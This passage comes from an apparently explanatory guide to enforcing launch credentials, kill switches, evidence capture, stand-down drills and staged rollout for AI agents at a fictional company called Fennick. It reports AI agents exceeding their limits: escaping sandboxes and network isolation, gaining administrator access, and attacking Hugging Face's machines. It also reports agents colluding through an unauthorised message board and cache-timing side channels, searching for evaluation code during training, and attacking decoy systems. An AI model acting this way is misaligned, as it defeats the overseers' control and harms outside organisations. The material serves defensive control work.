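To verify the termination, Fennick should look outside the dead process tree for activity linked to the run, such as model requests, scheduled jobs and attempts to use its credentials. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary of the guide, says operators should pause similar agents and investigate whether they took part or escaped the same control. If Fennick finds a rogue agent on one notebook server, it could freeze the other uncredentialed agents there while somebody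 checks them.

### Killing legitimate work by mistake

The worst mistakes come from killing too large a group of processes. On Fennick's shared notebook server, 40 analysts' notebooks run under one parent process. If the control kills that parent's tree to stop one agent, every analyst loses unsaved work. The same can happen if the control kills a cgroup that contains all the server's notebooks. Fennick should start each notebook in its own cgroup and configure the control never to kill a group that contains processes from more than one run. When the control finds such a group, it can instead cut off the agent's model access and call an engineer.

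Some helpers serve several agents at once. For example, two authorised agents might use an MCP server that a rogue agent started. Killing the server is correct under the rule, but the authorised agents will fail in ways that are hard to explain unless the control notifies their owners. It is simpler to start shared servers separately, with their own credentials.

Like the loss of model access, a forced kill can leave data half-written. Programs can protect a file by writing the new version under a temporary name and renaming it only when it is complete. Most databases undo an unfinished transaction when the connection drops, but they can't undo transactions the agent has already committed. If an agent moves customer records in 50 separate transactions and dies after the 30th, Fennick needs a record of how far the agent got.

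Locks cause a similar problem. Linux releases its own file locks when a process dies, but some programs use an ordinary file as a lock. Git creates a file called `index.lock` while it updates its index, and if a kill leaves that file behind, many later git commands fail until somebody deletes it. A clean-up script could remove such files after confirming that the whole group is dead. Otherwise it might remove a lock that a surviving process is still using.

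Freezing doesn't avoid these problems. A frozen process keeps its locks and open transactions, so other programs may have to wait for it. Remote services may close its connections, and a five-minute token may expire. Fennick should therefore limit each freeze, perhaps to 15 minutes, after which the control kills the tree unless an engineer has cleared it.

The harm from a mistaken kill also depends on how much work the agent has done. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the median task took only about eight minutes, although starting the container and the agent took up 31% to 48% of the total time. A killed agent has to repeat that start-up and loses the context the model has built up. On a ten-hour task, the lost context could be most of the day's work. Harnesses that regularly save their state outside the agent's memory would reduce the loss.

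Fennick should write these choices down before it switches to enforce mode. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a policy that states the intended response to each defined scenario, and systems that can carry it out automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also recommend shutdown policies for failed controls and for monitors that are down or have been tampered with. Fennick's policy might look like this.

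| Situation | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A known agent's credential fails to renew | Short grace period and an alert | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after 30 seconds |
| An unrecognised agent has no credential | Freeze the cgroup and save evidence | Kill it unless an engineer clears it within 15 minutes |
| An agent uses a revoked credential | Refuse the request and kill the cgroup | Pause similar agents and investigate |
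| The monitor is down or altered | Freeze agents with access to sensitive systems | Restore the monitor before unfreezing them |

The measure in the last row is the most disruptive because it stops agents that have done nothing wrong. Fennick could restrict it to the few agents whose mistakes would be hardest to repair.

### Saving evidence before the kill

Killing the process tree erases whatever the agent's processes held in memory, which may include the model's recent context, pending commands and the agent's credentials. Some harnesses save a transcript to disk, but an agent that can write to that disk may be able to change the transcript.

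Fennick probably can't recover the same information by running the task again. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop raised this difficulty, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. When Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and ended in entirely different solutions that changed different numbers of files.

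While the process tree is frozen, Fennick can copy its memory without anything changing. In the same tests, Claude Code used about 185 MB when no tool was active, though a heavy test run could push the total to 4 GB. A disk that writes 1 GB a second would take about four seconds to save even the larger copy. The copy will probably contain working credentials, so Fennick has to restrict access to it and revoke those credentials.

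According to National Law Review, the guide says operators should also preserve the agent's environment, the sandbox and network logs, and the actions and tool calls that controls rejected, so far as an investigation needs them. Companies that train their own models should also keep the model's weights and intermediate versions. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The guide also recommends that people check the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. If Fennick used the same model as the agent to review the transcript, the reviewer might have the same blind spots.

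Logs from the services that an agent used are harder for it to alter. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guide for naming only the model, the harness, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor. He argues that it should also cover identities and access tokens, because deployed agents act through them and don't write the records of their use. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument fits Fennick's situation well, because after a kill the database's own log is the best way to find out what the agent did with its password.

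Fennick doesn't need a full memory copy every time it terminates a process tree. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. An analyst's agent that had no credential but did what the analyst asked probably wouldn't qualify, and the ordinary violation record should be enough. The definition also counts actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so it excludes them. Fennick should still save full evidence in those cases, because it will need to find out what the attacker obtained.

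### What current products can stop

The security company CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian product includes a feature called AI Kill Switch. It lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, prevent it from starting again on chosen machines and cut its access to the company network. It also records each action in an audit trail. This covers much of what Fennick wants, but accounts differ on where it stops a running agent. The trade outlet DQ Channels reports that CrowdStrike's software currently stops execution "at the Gateway", with termination on the machine "planned next". Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* paraphrases the company's press release as saying that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs.

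If DQ Channels is right, the current version is closer to denial than to termination. A gateway can block requests that pass through it, but build 420 and helper 430 might never send one. A customer should ask CrowdStrike what happens to an agent's background processes, and then test the answer.

NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in October 2026, runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, that sits on the agent's only path to its model. NVIDIA says Sentry inspects the agent's traffic and memory from outside the computer that runs the agent, so an agent that took over that computer couldn't switch Sentry off. NVIDIA also claims that Sentry can contain threats "in milliseconds", but that figure isn't comparable with Control Room's 35 seconds because the two measure different things.

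Containing an agent at the network can stop a leak that passes through that hardware, but it presumably leaves the agent's processes running on the main processor, so they could still delete local files. Fennick would also need a cgroup kill, and would probably want the order to come from outside the machine for the reason NVIDIA gives.

Neither product removes the need to identify the right agent. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Launch credentials help identify which agent to stop, because each process tree should match one run with a known owner.

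### The stand-down drill

An operator can test the whole procedure with a stand-down drill. In Homeland Security News Wire's definition, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. The outlet argues that no agent should get system access until it has passed this drill. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response and recovery.

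The drill has to include agents that work together, because a test of a single agent can't show whether an operator can find the others. METR found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping one of them would have left the rest with everything it had shared.

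Fennick could build its drill around the cases a simple kill would miss. On test machines, an engineer starts a coordinating agent that launches three others. One starts a detached helper like process 430, another has Docker start a container, and the third submits a job to the scheduler for the next hour. The engineer also copies one agent's token to a second machine and runs an unrelated, authorised agent alongside the group. Then someone who doesn't know these details gives the order to stop the group.

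Fennick measures how long it takes for the last process to exit and the last model request to fail. It tries the copied token and waits to see whether the delayed job starts. It also checks that the evidence is readable and that the unrelated agent is still working. A control that kills the unrelated agent fails part of the test, even if it stops everything else within five seconds.

One successful drill is weak evidence. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only if the drills resemble real cases. Fennick should vary the drills and run some while the credential service or the monitor is down.

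Scripted agents also don't resist termination. The guide tells operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. Fennick could test this by asking a capable agent to keep a process alive through the shutdown. The guide limits such tests to settings where an agent that goes beyond its instructions couldn't harm critical systems, so Fennick would need isolated machines with no real credentials.

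Operators can use a real shutdown to design a better drill. National Law Review reports that the guide recommends confirming that monitors, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before any agents are restarted. It also suggests replaying the agent's recorded actions to check that the strengthened controls would have caught them. If helper 430 survived the first kill, Fennick can recreate the four processes on a test machine and see whether the repaired control ends them all.

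## Whether to monitor first, and when to switch

A control that passes every drill can still do damage if Fennick switches it on at the wrong time. Vendors usually advise monitoring first. Their argument assumes that false denials are harmful, that nobody knows in advance where they will come from, that recording violations reveals their sources, and that the harm unauthorised agents do while the control only records them is tolerable. The last premise has become much harder to defend as agents have become more capable, but the other three have weaknesses too.

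### Testing the argument for monitoring first

How much a false denial disrupts work depends heavily on where it happens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced stronger safeguards for the company's Astra model, warns users that extra safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task came through OpenAI's programming interface, it stops. The same mistake can therefore delay one customer by a minute and make another lose a whole job. Fennick's analysts are like the first customer because they see the error and can ask for help, whereas nobody is watching when a job fails at three in the morning.

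The claim that nobody knows the sources in advance fits most established companies. TechRadar's *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, a column by the marketing chief of the security company Morphisec, recommends two weeks in monitor mode to find the legitimate workflow that nobody mentioned. It says "There's always one" but gives no data. Fennick has this problem only because it was running thousands of agents before it had a rule. A company starting its first agent has no forgotten launch paths and can require credentials from the beginning. Fennick can do the same on any new path it builds.

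Recording violations reveals many causes of false denials, but it misses jobs that don't run during the monitoring period and can't show how a program reacts to a refusal. It also reveals less over time. If the last new kind of legitimate violation appeared in week three, Fennick probably won't learn much from weeks four to ten and would learn more by refusing launches in a small group.

The July incident shows how badly a tolerated violation can turn out. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal package server on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. A reviewer who saw only that note could reasonably have judged it harmless. Two weeks later, an agent used the same server to reach the internet. By 26 June, agents had administrator access to it. OpenAI had rebuilt the server and revoked the agents' credentials by 8 July, but agents regained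 internet access that day and set up a new message board. On 11 July, they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

Because the agents shared what they found, an unchecked agent could lead to more harm than it could do alone. When a model is still in training, tolerating a violation may also teach the model to repeat it. OpenAI saw agents in one training run search more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code. The training reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks that reinforcement may have made the resulting model more inclined to use similar techniques in July. Fennick doesn't train models, so it avoids the training risk.

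A defender of monitoring could reply that the real failure was the slow response. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, which should have been enough time to stop the runs. But OpenAI had improved those monitors after learning from the same incident, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be.

A fast response also depends on people being willing to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. About a month later, the run that reached an outside chatbot continued for some 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the 30-minute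 rule covered that alert, but if it did, the rule failed within five weeks of publication.

The harm is clearly tolerable when the agent can't reach anything real. OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. It put decoy targets in a simulated environment and set its safeguards to observe without intervening. Astra never tried to access the decoys, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of tests. Fennick could monitor unfamiliar agents in the same way on machines with no customer data and no route to the internet. It can't do this for the 80 notebook launches that lack credentials, because analysts use those agents for real work.

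Monitoring first is reasonable for agents that can do only limited, reversible harm, or that somebody will stop quickly. It is a poor default for agents that can find unknown security flaws and have a network to use them on.

### Stopping everything and readmitting work

An operator can also enforce the new rule from the start by stopping every agent, reviewing each kind of work and readmitting it once it complies. This limits the harm immediately and gives owners a reason to come forward. In monitor mode, a notebook owner can ignore a request to add credentials and keep working, but after a full stop the owner can't work until somebody fixes the notebook.

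OpenAI came close to this approach twice in 2026. Both halts were responses to agents that had got past its network isolation, not to missing credentials.

| | After the July incident | After the September incident |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI halted | Frontier-model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access; reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
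| How long | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; until 28 August for the largest planned run | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Main conditions for return | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A confirmed fix, further attack tests and no live internet during training |

The first halt was partial, and Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that on 20 July the company shut down the container service its training runs used, then restored it with significant restrictions. Staff reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, but others needed changes first. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments.

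The September halt began with the agent that reached a chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused the rest. It decided not to resume training that model, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but Business Standard takes 20 September from OpenAI's report. The later date fits the 11-day pause in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

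During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments, with no network connection or shared writable files, exchanged information through small differences in processor cache timing. OpenAI could have run these tests without pausing, but its frontier models would have kept training on systems with those flaws.

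Halting a run doesn't guarantee that the review will find every problem. OpenAI tightened its network isolation after July and restarted its largest run on 28 August, but the DNS gap came to light 23 days later.

OpenAI says the stronger security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total in money. On 7 August, it further restricted Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall, so very little hardware sat idle. The figures don't show how much the delayed Astra research was worth, or whether the work that replaced it was nearly as useful.

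Work that moves elsewhere can also escape the control. OpenAI's researchers moved to other models on the company's own systems, but a Fennick analyst who can't start an approved agent might use a personal account with an outside provider. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, who expected the length and robustness of OpenAI's effort to depend partly on market pressure. The same article reports that Anthropic's position in August was that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September the company had disclosed pausing the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

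A complete stop also interrupts the work that keeps a company safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its stricter environments first, and Fennick would have to readmit its disaster-recovery job early for the same reason. It shouldn't wait for complaints before deciding what to readmit, as administrators sometimes do when they switch off an old server to find its owner. People might not notice that a recovery job has stopped until there is a disaster.

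### A rule for when to switch

Fennick can compare what enforcement would save each day with what it would cost. It should enforce when

d · v · H > f · C

Here *v* is the number of harmful uncredentialed launches a day, *H* is the loss from each, and *d* is the share of that loss that enforcement prevents. The number of legitimate uncredentialed launches a day is *f*, and *C* is the cost of each false denial.

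Suppose enforcement would prevent 90% of the harm, and a harmful launch happens once in 1,000 days and costs $1 million. Enforcement would then save 0.9 × 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $900 a day. Each week, 80 notebook launches and 20 recovery launches still lack credentials. If each false denial costs $200, enforcement would cost about $2,857 a day, so Fennick should keep monitoring. Once the notebooks issue credentials, only the 20 recovery launches remain, the cost falls to about $571 a day, and enforcement is worth it. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how easily changing them changes the answer.

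| Case | Legitimate launches refused per week | Cost of each | Loss from a harmful launch | Prevention per day | False denials per day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks and recovery job lack credentials | 100 | $200 | $1 million | $900 | $2,857 | Monitor |
| The same, with a larger possible loss | 100 | $200 | $10 million | $9,000 | $2,857 | Enforce |
| Only the recovery job lacks credentials | 20 | $200 | $1 million | $900 | $571 | Enforce |
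| The same, with a costly recovery job | 20 | $5,000 | $1 million | $900 | $14,286 | Monitor |

At 20 refusals a week, monitoring is the better choice if a false denial costs more than $315. A failed recovery rehearsal could easily cost more than that, because it leaves the backups untested. But the last row doesn't justify leaving the whole company in monitor mode, since Fennick could fix the recovery job, or exempt it and enforce the rule everywhere else.

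The hardest number to estimate is *v*. If Fennick records no harmful launches in 60 days, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of one every 20 days. At that rate, prevention would be worth $45,000 a day, 50 times the figure in the example. Fennick would need 3,000 days without a harmful launch, more than eight years, to lower the limit to one every 1,000 days. It therefore has to estimate *v* from what its agents can do and from incidents elsewhere, then check whether it would make the same decision with a much higher estimate.

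The value of *d* should include only the harm that enforcement prevents beyond what monitoring prevents. If engineers who respond to alerts would avert half the loss, enforcement adds 0.4 instead of 0.9. Prevention is then worth $400 a day, and Fennick should keep monitoring even at 20 false denials a week. A good response team can therefore justify a longer wait before enforcement. Agents that find a way around a refusal also lower *d*.

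A company that counts only its own losses will probably set *H* too low. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and those organisations bear some of the cost. The formula also treats one loss of $10 million like ten losses of $1 million. If the single loss would bankrupt Fennick, it should switch earlier than the formula suggests.

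The same calculation shows why a complete stop suits an emergency. Stopping every agent at Fennick would deny about 14,286 launches a day and cost nearly $2.9 million at $200 each, though $200 is probably too high for a short halt because much of the work can wait. No plausible risk on an ordinary day justifies that expense. But if Fennick sees signs of an attack in progress and expects one harmful launch a day at $10 million each, prevention is worth $9 million a day, which is more than the stop costs.

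### Enforcing first where the danger is greatest

Fennick can enforce the rule for some resources while only monitoring others. Suppose six of the 80 uncovered notebook launches each week read the customer database, and the database accounts for 90% of the expected loss. If Fennick requires a launch credential for access to the database, prevention is worth $810 a day and false denials cost about $171. Fennick can therefore enforce the rule for the database immediately and leave the other notebooks in monitor mode. The recovery job restores this database, so it would need an exemption until it has credentials.

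When OpenAI readmitted work, it applied its strictest security requirements first to Astra and cybersecurity workloads. It later applied Control Room's fail-closed mode in a similar order.

It is hard to know where the danger is. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The monitors didn't cover the evaluations that led to the breach. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

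Fennick would do better to rank its agents by what they can access than by how likely they seem to misbehave. It can look up which accounts have access to customer data, whereas judging an agent's likely behaviour is mostly guesswork. But the agents in July gained access that nobody had given them, so an agent with internet access or a powerful model should rank higher than its permissions suggest.

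TechRadar's column recommends nearly the opposite, starting with a small group of prohibited tools that have an obvious approved replacement. False denials then do little harm and staff can practise, but the worst exposure remains. Fennick can do both at once, because a ban on one unapproved coding tool and a credential check at the database affect few of the same people.

### Switching one path at a time

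Fennick's scheduler, developer terminals and test pipeline already issue credentials for every launch, so they can switch to enforcement while the notebooks are still being repaired. Even there, Fennick should start with a small group of machines or jobs.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen otherwise. On July 19, the company sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed at every startup often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand.

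Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but the faulty file was a separate kind of update, containing instructions for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike sent those updates to everyone at once. It later found that the new instructions needed 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, an error that earlier tests had missed. CrowdStrike then added checks, began releasing these updates in stages, and let customers control when their machines received them.

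A crash differs from a false denial, and a mistake at Fennick would mostly affect Fennick. But a change to a policy file can stop as much work as a change to the control's own code, so both need a staged release. Fennick also needs a way to switch off the control on a machine where the control has already failed.

Suppose Fennick first enforces the rule on 1% of scheduler jobs, or 800 launches a week. If a week passes with no false denials, the false denial rate could still be as high as about 0.375%, or 300 a week across the whole scheduler. After a week with no false denials at 10%, that limit falls to about 30 a week. These limits assume that the small group resembles the rest, so Fennick should include some of every type of job. Testing only the engineering team's jobs would not show how the rule affects the finance team's.

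On each path, Fennick should turn on denial before termination, because denial is easier to reverse. For the first two weeks, it could refuse new uncredentialed launches and let running agents finish, except those with revoked credentials. It can turn on termination once each run has its own cgroup and the control has passed its drills. Before then, termination might kill somebody else's work.

Developer terminals allow a gentler stage between monitoring and denying. Keeper's product can hold an agent until the user gives a written justification, confirms their identity with a second login step or gets an administrator's approval. Fennick could let an engineer start an uncredentialed agent this way for a few weeks, so that a false denial delays the engineer by a minute instead of an afternoon. A written reason alone is weak evidence, because an agent might be able to write one. The second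 login step is better if the agent can't reach the engineer's phone or security key. These checks don't help with scheduled jobs that run at night.

#### Exit criteria

Fennick should write down what each path has to achieve before it leaves monitor mode, and do so before anyone is under pressure to finish. The Next Web reports an argument by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner that pacing AI development should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. The same reasoning applies to monitoring, because thirty quiet days prove little if the monthly finance job didn't run. Fennick's criteria for a path might be:

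- Every known legitimate launch has carried a valid credential for a full monthly cycle, including jobs that engineers triggered on purpose because they normally run only after a failure.
- Each remaining violation has an explanation and a named owner.
- A mixed small group has spent two weeks in enforce mode without an unexplained false denial.
- Someone on call can repair a missing credential within 15 minutes, at any hour.
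- The rollback has worked on a test machine with the control deliberately broken.

Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. TechRadar's column suggests measuring the complaint rate before expanding enforcement, which works for notebooks and terminals, where a user is present to complain, but not for automated jobs. It also suggests reporting the number of enforcement actions to management. A team that wants to look effective could raise that number by refusing legitimate work, and a rollout with excellent coverage might refuse almost nothing.

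#### Exemptions and rollback

Some legitimate agents won't be ready on time. An exemption lets one of them run without a credential while the rule applies to everything else on its path. Each exemption should cover one job, name an owner and expire on a fixed date. TechRadar's column rightly points out that an agent with no owner can't be fixed or exempted, so Fennick has to find owners before it switches.

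The recovery job could have a 30-day exemption, with reminders to its owner two weeks before it ends and again two days before. If the owner asks for an extension, somebody outside the team should decide, since the team has an incentive to keep renewing the exemption. Fennick should count its exemptions each month. If the number rises from four to 40, the company is returning to monitor mode without having decided to.

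When enforcement goes wrong on a path, a rollback should return only that path to monitor mode. The control should still refuse revoked credentials during the rollback. The rollback should expire after, say, 24 hours, and enforcement would then resume unless an engineer extends the rollback and records a reason. In the small-group stage, Fennick could trigger the rollback automatically if refusals rise far above the expected number. Fennick should remove that trigger before expanding, because an attacker could otherwise switch off enforcement by starting hundreds of agents that the control will refuse.

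### Rollouts that stay in monitor mode

No AI laboratory has published an account of taking launch credentials from monitoring through to termination. TechRadar's column says companies nearly always stall after compiling a list of their agents, but it offers no survey, and its author's employer sells security software. Better evidence comes from older systems that millions of organisations have had years to finish deploying.

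DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail servers how to handle messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. With `p=none`, the owner doesn't ask those servers to block anything but can receive reports about the messages. With the stricter settings, `quarantine` and `reject`, the owner asks servers to treat forged messages as suspicious or refuse them. Owners can use the reports to find legitimate senders they had forgotten, such as a payroll service, and then move to a stricter setting, but many have stayed at `p=none`.

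External rules can even make `p=none` look like the goal. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC from organisations that send large volumes of email, but they accepted `p=none`, so a company could comply without asking anyone to stop forged messages. If Fennick's management asks only whether every path "has the control", a path in monitor mode will also pass.

Websites have had similar trouble with Content Security Policy, whose report-only mode works like Fennick's monitor mode. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth et al., 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow policies on 10,000 highly ranked sites over several years, and documented a long struggle to restrict which content a page may load. Its survey of site operators found that many had given up because of the system's complexity. They needed simpler pages or simpler rules, not a longer reporting period, just as Fennick's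 notebooks need a launcher that obtains credentials automatically.

Fennick has an advantage over both systems because its management can set a date for all its teams, while nobody runs all the world's domains and websites. But it has a similar problem with incentives. The owner of an email domain has to deal with any lost mail, while forged messages mostly harm the people who receive them. At Fennick, the notebook team would suffer the false denials, and the team responsible for customer data would suffer the leak. If the notebook team alone decides when to start enforcement on its path, it may never do so.

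A deadline helps only if something happens when it arrives. Suppose Fennick gives notebooks 90 days and they still don't meet the criteria. Fennick could begin enforcement on day 90 for every notebook launch without a dated exemption. Enforcing the rule without exemptions would break work that the company knows is legitimate, and extending the deadline automatically would make it meaningless. An executive who wants to keep the whole path in monitor mode would have to sign a statement that accepts the risk and gives the estimated daily loss, then sign again 30 days later.
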